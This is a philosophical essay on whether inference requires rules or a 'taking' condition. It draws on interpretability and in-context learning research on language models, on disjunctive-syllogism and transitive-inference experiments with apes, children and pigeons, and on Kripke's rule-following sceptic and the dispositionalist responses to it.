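Whether or not we call these processes inferences, we can ask whether a system has one state corresponding to a rule or merely many separate responses that fit it. In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans proposed a way to find out. He imagined a language with a hundred sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. One theory of the language has a hundred clauses, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has a clause for each name and each predicate, and a principle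 for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to any given sentence, so what a speaker takes the sentences to mean cannot by itself show which theory the speaker tacitly knows.

Evans answered that a disposition, in the sense that matters, is an underlying state that causes and explains what the speaker does. One speaker might have a hundred such states, one for each sentence. Another might have twenty, so that she uses the same state whenever she understands a sentence containing the name "Ada". They understand the same sentences, but we can tell them apart in other ways:

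- **Damage.** If the second speaker loses the state for "Ada", she stops understanding all ten sentences about Ada. When the first speaker loses a state, she loses one sentence.
- **Learning.** When the second speaker learns an eleventh name from a sentence or two, she can understand it with all the other predicates. The first speaker has to learn ten new sentences separately.

Evidence from brain damage alone could mislead, because if the first speaker's ten states for sentences about Ada lay side by side in her brain, one small injury might destroy them all. It would be a strange coincidence if her learning followed the same pattern.

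Evans didn't think such tacit knowledge was belief. A rat that avoids a food after being sick has a disposition that affects only what it eats. A man who believes the food is poisonous can avoid it, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up immunity. The speaker's state for "Ada" is like the rat's disposition, since it is used only to understand sentences.

Martin Davies generalised the test in *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989). On his account, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single state is the common cause of the transitions that fit the rule. The state needn't represent the rule, so the system doesn't have to consult or apply it, and Boghossian's regress never starts. In this respect the account resembles Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's idea of a rule built into the architecture, though Davies's isn't limited to rules of logic. For reasoning, the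 test is whether one state causes a woman's steps from rain to wet streets, from fingerprints to the butler and from a bicycle to a hiding place, or whether she has a separate habit for each.

The test also bears on Rescorla's dispute with Orlandi. Adams and her colleagues found that after people experienced altered lighting in one visual task, its effect carried over to a different one. This suggests that a single state, corresponding to an assumption about light, affects both tasks. Orlandi could accept this and still deny that the state represents anything. A calculator also passes the test for addition, so passing it isn't enough for inference in any demanding sense.

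### Damage and learning in a network

Davies doubted that neural networks could strictly pass his test. A typical network uses largely the same weights for every input, so it has no separate part for each rule. He therefore thought descriptions of its tacit knowledge would be only approximately true. Researchers can now look for both of Evans's signs directly, because they can alter a network's internal states and control its training data.

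Subject-verb agreement is a clear example. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained models only on text where the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still made verbs agree in new sentences where many words separated the verb from its subject. When researchers in another study erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model became worse at agreement.

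Millière and Buckner stress that the second kind of evidence is better than merely being able to read the information off the model's activity, since a model may carry information that it doesn't use. Even so, the researchers erased information about the nouns in particular sentences, which a rule for agreement would take as its input, so their result doesn't locate the rule itself. The spread of learning to new sentences is closer to what Evans had in mind. Together, the findings support attributing to the model tacit knowledge of something like a rule, in Davies's approximate sense, but they don't show that choosing "are" is the conclusion of an inference from beliefs.

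### Examples in a prompt

Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed, which engineers call in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", a model may continue with "Polish" without being told that the task is to give nationalities.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues offered an early theory of this ability in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assumed that each document in the training text has a hidden theme, which a model has to work out to predict what comes next. The examples in a prompt are then evidence about the prompt's theme. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the theme is nationality rather than occupation, and each example is ten times as probable if the theme is nationality. After two examples the odds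 are 100 to 4, or a probability of about 96 per cent. Xie and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions an ideal predictor's answers approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, and they found in-context learning in small networks trained on artificial text of this kind.

The proof concerns what a perfect predictor of such text would output, not how a network produces its output. It is therefore compatible with Orlandi's reading of vision, on which the system behaves as if it inferred. Even as a description of behaviour, the theory has had mixed results. In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested a requirement that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.7, then generates several more tosses itself before predicting again, its new predictions should still average 0.7, because the tosses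 it generated give it no new information. They found that language models violated this requirement, and concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

Work from 2025 is more favourable, with qualifications. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Ritwik Gupta and colleagues gave language models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models often started with poor priors but then revised their predictions roughly as Bayes's rule prescribes. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small networks on mixtures of tasks. They predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly by combining two Bayesian predictors, one that expects only tasks seen in training and one that expects any task of the same general kind. They did not use the networks' weights, so their success concerns only the networks' behaviour.

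Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a more natural problem, in which they had to learn a user's preferences from the flights the user chose over several rounds. The models fell far short of a Bayesian standard and improved little after the first round. The researchers then trained them to imitate a Bayesian program's guesses, including the mistakes it made when it still had little information. The models became much better at learning preferences about flights, and also about hotels and online shopping, which the training hadn't covered. Evans's test is meant to detect this kind of spread in learning, but the training adjusted many weights at once and might have improved several separate abilities.

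These findings suggest that in simple settings, and after suitable training in harder ones, models come close to inference in Kiefer's minimal sense, which requires only revising probabilities in a broadly rational way. None of the findings shows a rule operating on the structure of sentence-like states, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, or a model taking its premises to support its conclusion, as Boghossian requires. *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* points out that a Bayesian model relating only inputs to outputs leaves the mechanism open, but its users need not treat its probabilities as fictions. Looking inside the network is therefore a further step, and one can take the Bayesian description seriously without it.

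### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute network built to imitate it. The substitute's units, called features, often correspond to recognisable topics, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. The researchers found that "Dallas" activated features related to Texas, and that these, together with features related to naming a capital, led to "Austin".

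They then suppressed the Texas features and substituted the activity that another prompt had produced for California. The model now answered "Sacramento". With Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely only on a stored link between the whole question and its answer. If it did, there would be no representation of Texas to swap. The result also fits Evans's pattern, because changing one internal state changes the answer as the new state's content would lead us to expect. However, the researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" working alongside the route through Texas, and they said their methods gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

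Whether the step through Texas is an inference depends on what the features represent. For Kiefer, inference requires states that can be true or false, and "Texas" alone is neither. In this prompt, though, the features may represent that the city in question is in Texas, which is true of Dallas and would be false of Oakland. If so, the model meets Kiefer's minimal notion of inference. Orlandi's comparison with a smoke detector also seems less apt here than for early vision, because the features concern something the prompt doesn't mention, and later processing uses them accordingly.

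Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would want to know how the model gets from Texas to Austin. It might have a separate link for each state and its capital. Each step would then be a fixed routine, like the one in their imagined system that always goes from rain to wet streets. Or "Texas" and "capital" might each activate several words, with "Austin" the one they share. The swap would work in either case, so it doesn't show that a logical rule connects the steps, or that anything in the model takes the fact that Dallas is in Texas as a reason to answer "Austin".

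## Inference without reflection in animals and infants

People have credited dogs with reasoning since antiquity, though a dog can't tell anyone what it took as a reason. In a story that ancient writers attribute to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a dog tracks its prey to a place where three paths part. It sniffs at two of them, smells nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that the prey took one of the three paths but neither of the first two, so the prey took the third. Logicians call this kind of argument ("A or B; not A; so B") a disjunctive syllogism. At Cambridge in 1615, John Preston argued that dogs use logic, using the example of a hound chasing a hare. In the account that the philosopher Andrew Aberdein quotes, the hound "smells out the minor with his nose", where the minor is the premise that the hare has not gone this way.

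Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, argues that probabilistic reasoning over a cognitive map, a mental representation of how places are laid out, explains the dog's behaviour equally well. Suppose the dog starts by treating the three paths as equally likely, and when a scent is present, its nose misses it one time in ten. After it has sniffed two paths and smelled nothing, the probability that the prey took the third is 5/6, so the dog has good reason to take that path. But it hasn't ruled out the other two, and it might turn back if it didn't find the prey. A still simpler dog would avoid any path that smelled of nothing and take the third because it was the only one left, without any view about where the prey had gone. All three dogs would behave the same way.

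### Two cups and four cups

In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call gave great apes a similar problem. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups, shows the ape that one cup is empty, and lets it choose. Apes often choose the other cup. According to *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2019), so do infants as young as 17 months and some individuals of almost every species tested. In *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, Mody and Carey (2016) gave 24 toddlers aged 23 months a version with buckets, and the toddlers chose the correct bucket on 78.5 per cent of trials.

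Mody and Carey point out that a child could pass this test without using a disjunctive syllogism. She might simply avoid the empty bucket. Or she might think "maybe A, maybe B", treating each bucket separately as a place where the ball could be. When she sees that A is empty, she rules it out and looks in B because she still thinks the ball might be there, but she is no more certain of it than before.

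To separate these possibilities, they used four cups in two pairs. An experimenter hid one sticker in each pair, out of the child's sight. A second experimenter then picked a cup that turned out to be empty. Its partner, the target cup, now had to contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair still had an even chance of containing one. A child who only avoids empty cups, or who thinks "maybe" about each cup separately, has no reason to prefer the target. In training trials the children had three cups and saw a sticker go into the unpaired one, so they could find the certain cup without ruling out any other. There were 24 children in each age group.

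| Age | Chose the certain cup in training | Chose the target cup in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The children almost never chose the empty cup, so guessing among the other three would find the target a third of the time. Every group except the youngest did better than that in the test. Mody and Carey conclude that children aged three and over represented the two cups in a pair as alternatives, so they could use what they learned about one to draw a conclusion about the other.

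Rescorla's explanation, that the child adjusts probabilities, is still possible. When one cup turns out to be empty, the probability that its partner holds a sticker rises from a half to one, while the probability for each of the others stays at a half, so a child who adjusts probabilities will also choose the partner. Mody and Carey answer that the older children chose it as often as they chose the certain cup in training, which suggests that they were certain in both cases. But a child who was only much more confident about one cup than about the others would probably choose it just as often.

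Carey and Brian Leahy later took a more sceptical view in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020). They propose that young children and animals imagine only one way things might be, and treat it as fact until something contradicts it. In the four-cup task, such a child guesses where each sticker is. If one guess turns out to be the empty cup, she moves that guess to its partner. She then thinks she knows where both stickers are and picks either, so she chooses the target half the time. The 2½-year-olds' 36 per cent is rather low for this. The proposal also raises the score that older children have to beat from a third to a half. The five-year-olds clearly beat it, but the three-year-olds' 58 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing.

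Another, cruder strategy is to stay with the pair the experimenter has just touched and avoid the empty cup. But if someone takes a sticker out of one cup, its partner must be empty, and the child should switch to the other pair. *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations?*, a commentary on research with baboons, describes evidence that children of 2½ to four did not draw that conclusion, though they seemed to draw the one about the empty cup. Five-year-olds could draw both conclusions.

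Other studies put the ability earlier. In *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, 73 three-year-olds reliably chose a gumball machine that was certain to produce the gumball they wanted over one that only might. In *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism*, an experimenter told children which cup was empty, and even 2½-year-olds chose the target about 54 per cent of the time. This is reliably above a third but not reliably above a half, so whether it counts as success depends on whether Leahy and Carey are right about how children guess.

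### Apes that bet on their guesses

Apes do badly on tasks with three or four cups. In two earlier studies, chimpanzees chose between one cup that was sure to hold food and two cups that might hold it. They picked the sure cup only 44 per cent of the time in one study and 51 per cent in the other. This fits Leahy and Carey's proposal, but an ape might also fail because it loses track of two pieces of food or can't resist going after either one.

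Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, used a bet to avoid these demands. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one of which held a whole grape, and could trade its choice for half a grape before looking inside. The chimpanzees traded on about 11 per cent of trials when they had seen where the whole grape went, and on about 53 per cent when a screen had hidden the cups. If they had treated their guesses as facts, they should have traded no more often in the second case.

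In a later experiment, the experimenter lifted the cup the chimpanzee hadn't chosen and then offered the trade. If the lifted cup was empty, the chosen one had to contain the grape, and the chimpanzees traded their cup away only about 13 per cent of the time. If the grape was under the lifted cup, they traded about 71 per cent of the time. An ape that only avoided empty cups would not behave like this, because the empty cup was no longer on offer. An earlier version, with the half grape placed where the removed cup had stood, found no significant difference overall. The later result is still the best evidence that chimpanzees use what they learn about one cup to decide what is in another. Jones and Call acknowledge that the chimpanzees might have been adjusting a probability rather than deducing anything.

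The four-cup evidence is weaker. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) tested 19 apes of four species. When the experimenter revealed an empty cup, the apes should have chosen the other cup in that pair, but they switched to the other pair 60 per cent of the time. When the revealed cup held food, they should have switched, and did so 69 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 67 per cent in both cases. One orangutan did far better when she made the first choice herself, switching on 8 per cent of trials after an empty cup and 89 per cent after finding food. She could have been following a rule to stay after losing and switch after winning, so the researchers added trials with both pieces of food in one pair, where that rule gives the wrong answer. With the two kinds of trial mixed, the apes no longer solved the original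 problem reliably. Jones and Call suspect that the task tests memory and self-control as much as logic.

Baboons did better in *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* (2021), though only four of the nine tested passed the preliminary trials. Three of the four reliably stayed with the right pair after finding an empty cup, but after finding food they performed at chance, like the younger children. A Grey parrot, Griffin, passed both the three-cup and the four-cup tasks and outperformed five-year-olds. One parrot is enough to show that the tasks don't require human language, although Griffin had spent years learning to use English words.

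All these tests involve something empty, so avoiding emptiness could explain at least some of the successes. Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026), in *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, replaced the cups with two breadsticks, one of them broken, and covered their middles. When the experimenter slid one end of each breadstick, the far end moved only if the breadstick was intact. In the first experiment, only one of twelve apes chose the intact breadstick more often than chance would predict. The researchers went on to try other cues in a series of ten experiments, and their overall conclusion favours the apes, but this first result suggests that the inference isn't easy for them.

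### Infants who cannot yet speak

Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them. Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues used this in *Precursors of Logical Reasoning in Preverbal Human Infants*, published in *Science* in 2018. Infants of 12 and 19 months watched animations of two objects whose top parts looked the same. Both went behind a screen, and a cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. When the other object came out, an infant could work out which one was in the cup. The infants looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object. When they could have worked out the answer, their pupils widened more and they looked towards the cup more than in scenes where they already knew what it held. Adults reacted similarly.

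Leahy and Carey's explanation also works here. The infant could guess which object is in the cup and change her guess if she sees that object elsewhere. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* showed that infants also use the answer. After working out which hidden object someone had chosen, they could judge whether the choice fitted what they knew of that person, and in a fourth experiment they used the choice to learn a new preference. The answer is therefore unlikely to be isolated in the way Stich's subdoxastic states are. But an infant could learn the same things from a corrected guess.

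Stronger evidence would show the same procedure being used on different topics. *A Continuity in Logical Development* looked for such a procedure in toddlers' eye movements, checking whether they glanced back at the competing answer before settling on the right one. The toddlers made this "double-check" when working out the meaning of a new word, a fact about people or the result of a race. This resembles Evans's test for a single state behind many responses, though looking back might just be how toddlers compare any two things.

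Even if the infant is only correcting a guess, she thinks that the other toy is in the cup because she saw the ball come out. Mody and Carey likewise say that all the rival explanations they consider involve some kind of reasoning. They designed their experiments to find out whether a child represents "or". That question matters to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who think inference requires a rule that works on the structure of thoughts, but much less to anyone who thinks that thoughts without such structure can be premises.

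### Pigeons that put things in order

Transitive inference is concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, list pigeons, rats, crows and their relatives, and monkeys among the animals that behave as if they could make such inferences. In a typical experiment, an animal sees pictures two at a time and gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. It then sees B and D together for the first time. Animals tend to choose B, even though B and D were each the rewarded choice in half of their training pairs.

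Learned values can explain this without any inference. One theory, developed for pigeons in 1991, holds that a picture's value comes partly from its own record and partly from the picture that beats it. Suppose A, which is always right, has a value of 1. B, C and D are right half the time, so each gets 0.5, plus a fifth of the value of the picture above it. The values are then:

- B = 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7
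- C = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64
- D = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.628

The pigeon prefers B to D because B has kept better company. It needn't represent any ranking.

In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys* (2019), Greg Jensen and colleagues varied reward sizes so that choosing by expected reward always conflicted with choosing by list order. The monkeys still learned to choose by order, so reward associations don't explain their choices. The monkeys seem to represent the order itself, as positions along a line.

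But an animal could have such a line without reasoning from one pair to the next. As Russin and colleagues explain, someone who works step by step makes more mistakes about items that are far apart, because there are more steps to get wrong, while someone who compares positions on a line makes fewer, because distant positions are easier to tell apart. Animals typically show the second pattern. The monkey that chooses B over D has gone beyond its training, but it may have built up the order gradually and then consulted it, without moving from premises to a conclusion.

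### Buckner's lions

Cameron Buckner, in *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019), defends a notion of inference that needs neither logical rules nor sentence-like thoughts. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a kick can kill, but the lions in his example have learned to hunt giraffes that are stuck in a sandy riverbed and can't kick. A lioness who sees a giraffe there judges that the scene resembles successful hunts, and attacks. For Buckner, this judgement of similarity is an inference about what to do. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, describe inference on his account as a "rarefied" form of association, and assume that a similar account would work for inferences about what to believe.

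The account has a good deal in its favour. The lioness responds to how the whole scene looks to her, not just to the giraffe, since she would stay away from the same giraffe on firm ground. The features she responds to do make the hunt safer. So the content of her judgement is relevant to why she acts, which wasn't true of the man whose fright over his cold medicine made his heart race. She can also be wrong. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that a storm has left a layer of sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe. She can't see the difference, so she attacks, and her inference is bad but still an inference. Finally, Buckner argues that animals can be sensitive to how strong a resemblance is, which gives them some control over whether to act on it. None of this requires the lioness to represent a rule and then apply it, so Boghossian's regress doesn't start.

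An obvious objection is that Buckner has only redescribed association, since associations can also depend on context. A rat can learn that a tone means food only when a light has come on first, and few people would say that the rat infers from the light and the tone that food is coming. Buckner can accept much of this, because he denies that there is a sharp boundary between association and inference. But he then has to explain why the lioness counts as inferring, while the rat, or the person who thinks of pepper on seeing salt, counts as only associating.

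It would help to know what changes the lioness's mind. Suppose she watches a zebra gallop across the riverbed, which shows that the sand is firm today. If she immediately leaves the giraffe alone, the softness of the sand was part of her reason for attacking. If she stops only after several kicks, she looks more like a dog that stops salivating when the bell no longer brings food. She could succeed at hunting giraffes in riverbeds in either case.

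### What this does to the taking condition

Boghossian could keep the taking condition and deny that any of these animals infer. No experiment described here refutes him, because even if a baboon's thoughts contained "or" and "not", they might contain nothing about support. But Boghossian counts Jack as inferring when Jack rules out the tree with Jill's bicycle, and the chimpanzee that sees a grape under one cup and gives up the other seems to be doing much the same thing. Boghossian can say that only Jack is responsible for his reasoning. Responsibility then separates the two cases, and we have no independent sign that Jack takes his premises to support his conclusion while the chimpanzee doesn't.

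He could instead make taking less demanding. The chimpanzee is readier to keep its cup when the other proves empty, and one might call that readiness taking the empty cup to support the conclusion that the grape is in its own. Such a taking might consist in Shea's feeling of reliability, although the bets measure confidence about where the grape is, not confidence in the inference. But if taking is only this readiness, it amounts to treating one thing as support for another, which McHugh and Way never denied. It also no longer explains why the chimpanzee draws its conclusion, because the readiness is just what drawing that conclusion looks like from outside.

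A simpler view is that the condition is false of inference in general, and at most true of the reflective kind that people can defend when challenged. The chimpanzees' bets are the best reason to hold this view. What they learned about one cup changed what they did about the other in the way it should have, and adding that they thought the evidence supported their conclusion would not improve the explanation. The pigeons' choices support neither side if learned values explain them, because the pigeons then made no inference against which to test the condition.

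## Kripke's sceptic and the view that dispositions fix the rule

Jones and Call could check whether their orangutan was following a simple stay-or-switch rule by adding trials on which that rule gave the wrong answer. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) leads to a harder case, in which the competing rules give the same answer on every trial anyone could run. Kripke offered his argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). Many philosophers call this reading of Wittgenstein "Kripkenstein". Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu survey the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following, revised in November 2026.

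### 68 + 57

Suppose the student who added 2 and 3 has done many sums since, but never with a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, so the sceptic can replace 57 with whatever number suits the person. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
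- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, perhaps she should answer 5.

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but he doubts that the speaker meant addition when she used "plus" in the past. He grants her a perfect memory, faultless powers of thought and access to every fact about her past behaviour and her mind that might bear on what she meant. If she still can't point to a fact that makes it true that she meant addition, he concludes that there is no such fact. Boghossian therefore distinguishes this argument from ordinary scepticism about knowledge, which questions whether our evidence is good enough. Hannah Ginsborg instead defends an epistemological reading of the argument.

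The sceptic asks what the student meant in the past because she can't coherently doubt what she means while she is speaking. But if nothing made it true yesterday that she meant addition, nothing makes it true today.

Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism* that it wouldn't help her to remember telling herself, "I mean plus, not quus", because the sceptic could reinterpret those words too. The sceptic could do the same with any image, feeling or intention that accompanied her sums.

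Kripke calls the sceptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild", but it is logically possible, so some fact should rule it out. He says that fact must pick out addition and exclude quus, and must also show why she is justified in answering 125.

### A cousin of modus ponens

The same doubt applies to the woman who concludes from last night's rain that the streets are wet. Her inference fits modus ponens, but it also fits a rule we can call quodus ponens:

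- From "P" and "if P then Q", conclude "Q" if the premises together contain fewer than a trillion words.
- Otherwise, conclude "not Q".

She would need nearly eight thousand years to read a trillion words at four words a second, day and night. Neither she nor anyone else will ever consider an argument on which the two rules differ.

Modus ponens is valid and quodus ponens isn't, but this doesn't show which rule she follows, because people do follow invalid rules. Her accepting the step for any P and Q doesn't show it either, since the sceptic can ask whether by "any" she has always meant "any short enough to read".

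The doubt also extends to her premises. Boghossian observes that the argument relies only on its target having content, so if it works at all, it works against thoughts as well as words. If nothing settles what "if" means in her thinking, nothing settles what she believes when she believes that if it rained, the streets are wet. Theories that explain inference by the contents of a thinker's states therefore assume that the sceptic can be answered.

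### What she would have said

The most natural answer is that the sceptic has considered only what the student did, not what she would have done. Before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, she was disposed to answer 125, just as a glass packed in wool is fragile before anything strikes it. The simplest form of dispositionalism holds that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum.

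This view answers the sceptic's original example. It would also explain meaning by something that plainly exists in nature, since we can describe dispositions without mentioning meaning. It avoids the regresses because a disposition works without anyone having to interpret or apply it. And it fits the way teachers find out what a pupil means by "plus", which is to set her sums she hasn't seen before.

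According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian counts two popular families of theory as dispositional. In one, the content of a thought depends on its role in reasoning. In the other, it depends on the thought's causes or the information the thought carries. Kripke's objections therefore threaten these theories as well as the simple dispositional view.

### The finitude problem

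The student's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished hearing them, so she isn't disposed to answer questions about them with the sum or anything else. Kripke's sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for these numbers, which Boghossian calls inaccessible. Her dispositions then fit both functions.

Simon Blackburn replied in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984) that ordinary dispositions are infinite in a harmless way. A glass is disposed to break at any of infinitely many places and times, even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Likewise, Blackburn says, the student's answer for an inaccessible number is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she is disposed to use.

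Miller and Sultanescu object that using a procedure is already following a rule. They also report Boghossian's 2015 objection. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with the same physical make-up it has here, but the student might need a brain the size of the universe to answer questions about inaccessible numbers. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she now has the potential to be world champion.

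Blackburn's defenders can describe the "procedure" more precisely. To add 68 and 57 on paper, the student looks at 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. She then looks at 6, 5 and the carried 1, and writes 12. A single column has only 200 possible cases, because there are a hundred pairs of digits, each with or without a carried 1. She has dispositions for all of them, and we can describe these as responses to marks on paper. If nothing in her keeps count of the columns, her response to a column doesn't depend on how many came before it. This makes an extended disposition to add more plausible than an extended disposition to beat Carlsen, since she would only have to do more of what she already does.

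The sceptic can still ask about the first column she would not live to reach. To say what she would write there, we have to suppose that she never dies or tires but still handles each column in the same way. We hold that fixed because we regard it as part of her adding, whereas we regard death as an interruption. But if she had been following a rule that required stopping at that column, death would have made her conform to it. The argument from columns excludes rivals that would need her to keep count, but it doesn't exclude rivals that differ from addition only where death or tiredness would stop her.

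### The error problem

Miller and Sultanescu describe Smith, who always forgets to carry. For 19 + 19 she gives 28, and for 68 + 57 she would give 115. We want to say that she means addition and gets the sums wrong. But if her dispositions fix what she means, she means the function of adding without carrying, and her answers are correct.

The same happens with reasoning. Some people regularly infer from the lack of rain that the streets aren't wet. Perhaps some of them are following a bad rule correctly, while others are following a good rule but repeatedly making mistakes. The simple dispositional view counts every regular mistake as correct use of a bad rule.

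Jared Warren, in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), limits the relevant dispositions to normal situations, in which nothing interferes with the person's general cognitive functioning, as being drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals would. Her disposition must also be stable, meaning that the ratio of wrong sums to right ones tends towards zero as she answers more questions. Warren allows that she could still make a mistake in these conditions, but it must be rational to feel nearly certain that she will give the correct sum. He accepts that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the problem of error.

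Miller and Sultanescu reply that someone could meet all these conditions and yet mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly. They argue that to exclude every such function, the description of normal situations would have to include the condition that she means addition. Warren could fairly answer that this begs the question against him, because he holds that meaning addition consists in having such a disposition. Smith is a harder case for him, because she is sober and well rested and her mistakes don't become rarer. Warren has to find something that interferes with her or accept that she doesn't mean addition.

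Henry Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* (2024), argues that Kripke's objections work only if each word gets its meaning from a separate disposition to use it. He thinks a holistic view, on which all of a person's dispositions together determine all her meanings, can survive them. On that view, if Smith counts two heaps of nineteen marbles, gets 38 and crosses out her earlier answer of 28, her dispositions to count, check and accept correction could give us grounds for calling 28 a mistake. Holism helps less with the finitude problem, because her dispositions, taken together, are still finite. If "plus" might mean quus, "count" and "check" might also have meanings that deviate at the same point.

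### What she will say and what she should say

Kripke's remaining objection is that the student's dispositions describe what she would do, not what she ought to do. The dispositionalist can predict that if she means addition, she will answer 125, but Kripke says that she *should* answer 125 if she is to keep to what she meant. He writes that "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

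Philosophers dispute whether meaning itself creates such obligations. Daniel Whiting thinks it creates obligations that other considerations can override. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss think it doesn't create any. If the student says "5" as a joke, her answer is incorrect given what she means by "plus", but it doesn't follow that she has done something she ought not to do. If the critics are right, the dispositionalist has to explain only why 125 is correct, and this part of Kripke's objection adds nothing to the problems of finitude and error.

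Other versions of the objection don't depend on obligations. Wright points out that the student generally knows what she means without observing herself, even though her meaning has to fit what she would say in situations she has never considered. A theory that equates meaning with a disposition must explain how she knows what she means so easily.

Ginsborg proposes that the student is disposed to respond in certain ways and also takes those responses to be appropriate, in a basic sense that doesn't require her to grasp a rule first. This resembles Broome's idea of an answer's seeming right. On Ginsborg's view, the student has an attitude to her answer that a glass doesn't have to its breaking. According to Miller and Sultanescu, though, the responses she ought to give in this basic sense can still fit more than one function.

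### Natural and uniform rules

If someone's dispositions fit several rules, something else might determine which one they are following. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), appeals to how natural the rules are. Kripke's example resembles an older puzzle about "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Lewis holds that the best interpretation of someone's words assigns them the most natural meanings that fit the data, so "green" means green and not grue. Adding isn't perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Someone who started with quus could define addition by a disjunction too, so naturalness can't depend on which words we have. Lewis thinks naturalness is objective, and that we need it anyway to explain what laws of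 nature are.

Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, illustrates the view with the cutting of a diamond. The jeweller taps only a small part of the surface, but the crystal splits along one of its natural planes. In the same way, a few imperfect answers might pick out one function over an infinite range. Burgess responds to the view with the "incredulous stare" that Lewis often met.

The proposal is well suited to the finitude problem, because we can use naturalness to choose between functions that fit all of a person's dispositions equally well. But Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that applies both to physical properties and to mathematical functions. Smith's answers are also a problem for the proposal. If the interpretation has to fit all of them, we can't interpret her as meaning addition. If we can ignore some of them, we need to know when a gain in naturalness justifies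 doing so.

Critics also object that the student doesn't work out what she means by finding the most natural function that fits her past answers. Lewis could reply that the facts that fix what she means needn't be the facts she uses to know it. He would still have to explain why we usually take her word for what she means but not for how the universe is organised.

James Shaw keeps Lewis's insight but drops the metaphysics. In *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023) he argues that the student means addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation, in the everyday sense of those words, of her "clearly good applications". This is closer to what most people would tell the sceptic than Lewis's theory is. But a reductive dispositionalist can't simply adopt it, because she would have to say which applications are good without using the notion of correctness she wants to explain.

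### A machine that fell from the sky

Kripke separately considers the reply that the student embodies a machine that carries out addition. Burgess sets out Kripke's arguments about machines, drawing on a long footnote in the book and a 1984 lecture in Austria in which Kripke spoke for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. In the lecture, Kripke argued against functionalism, the view that mental states, like the steps of a program, are defined by the part they play in a system, so that quite different hardware could have them.

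Kripke starts from the fact that any real machine is finite. An automaton with limited memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry 1. But it can multiply numbers only up to some length, because the amount it has to store grows with the numbers. So no such machine computes the whole multiplication function, and giving the right product every time can't be what makes a machine a multiplier.

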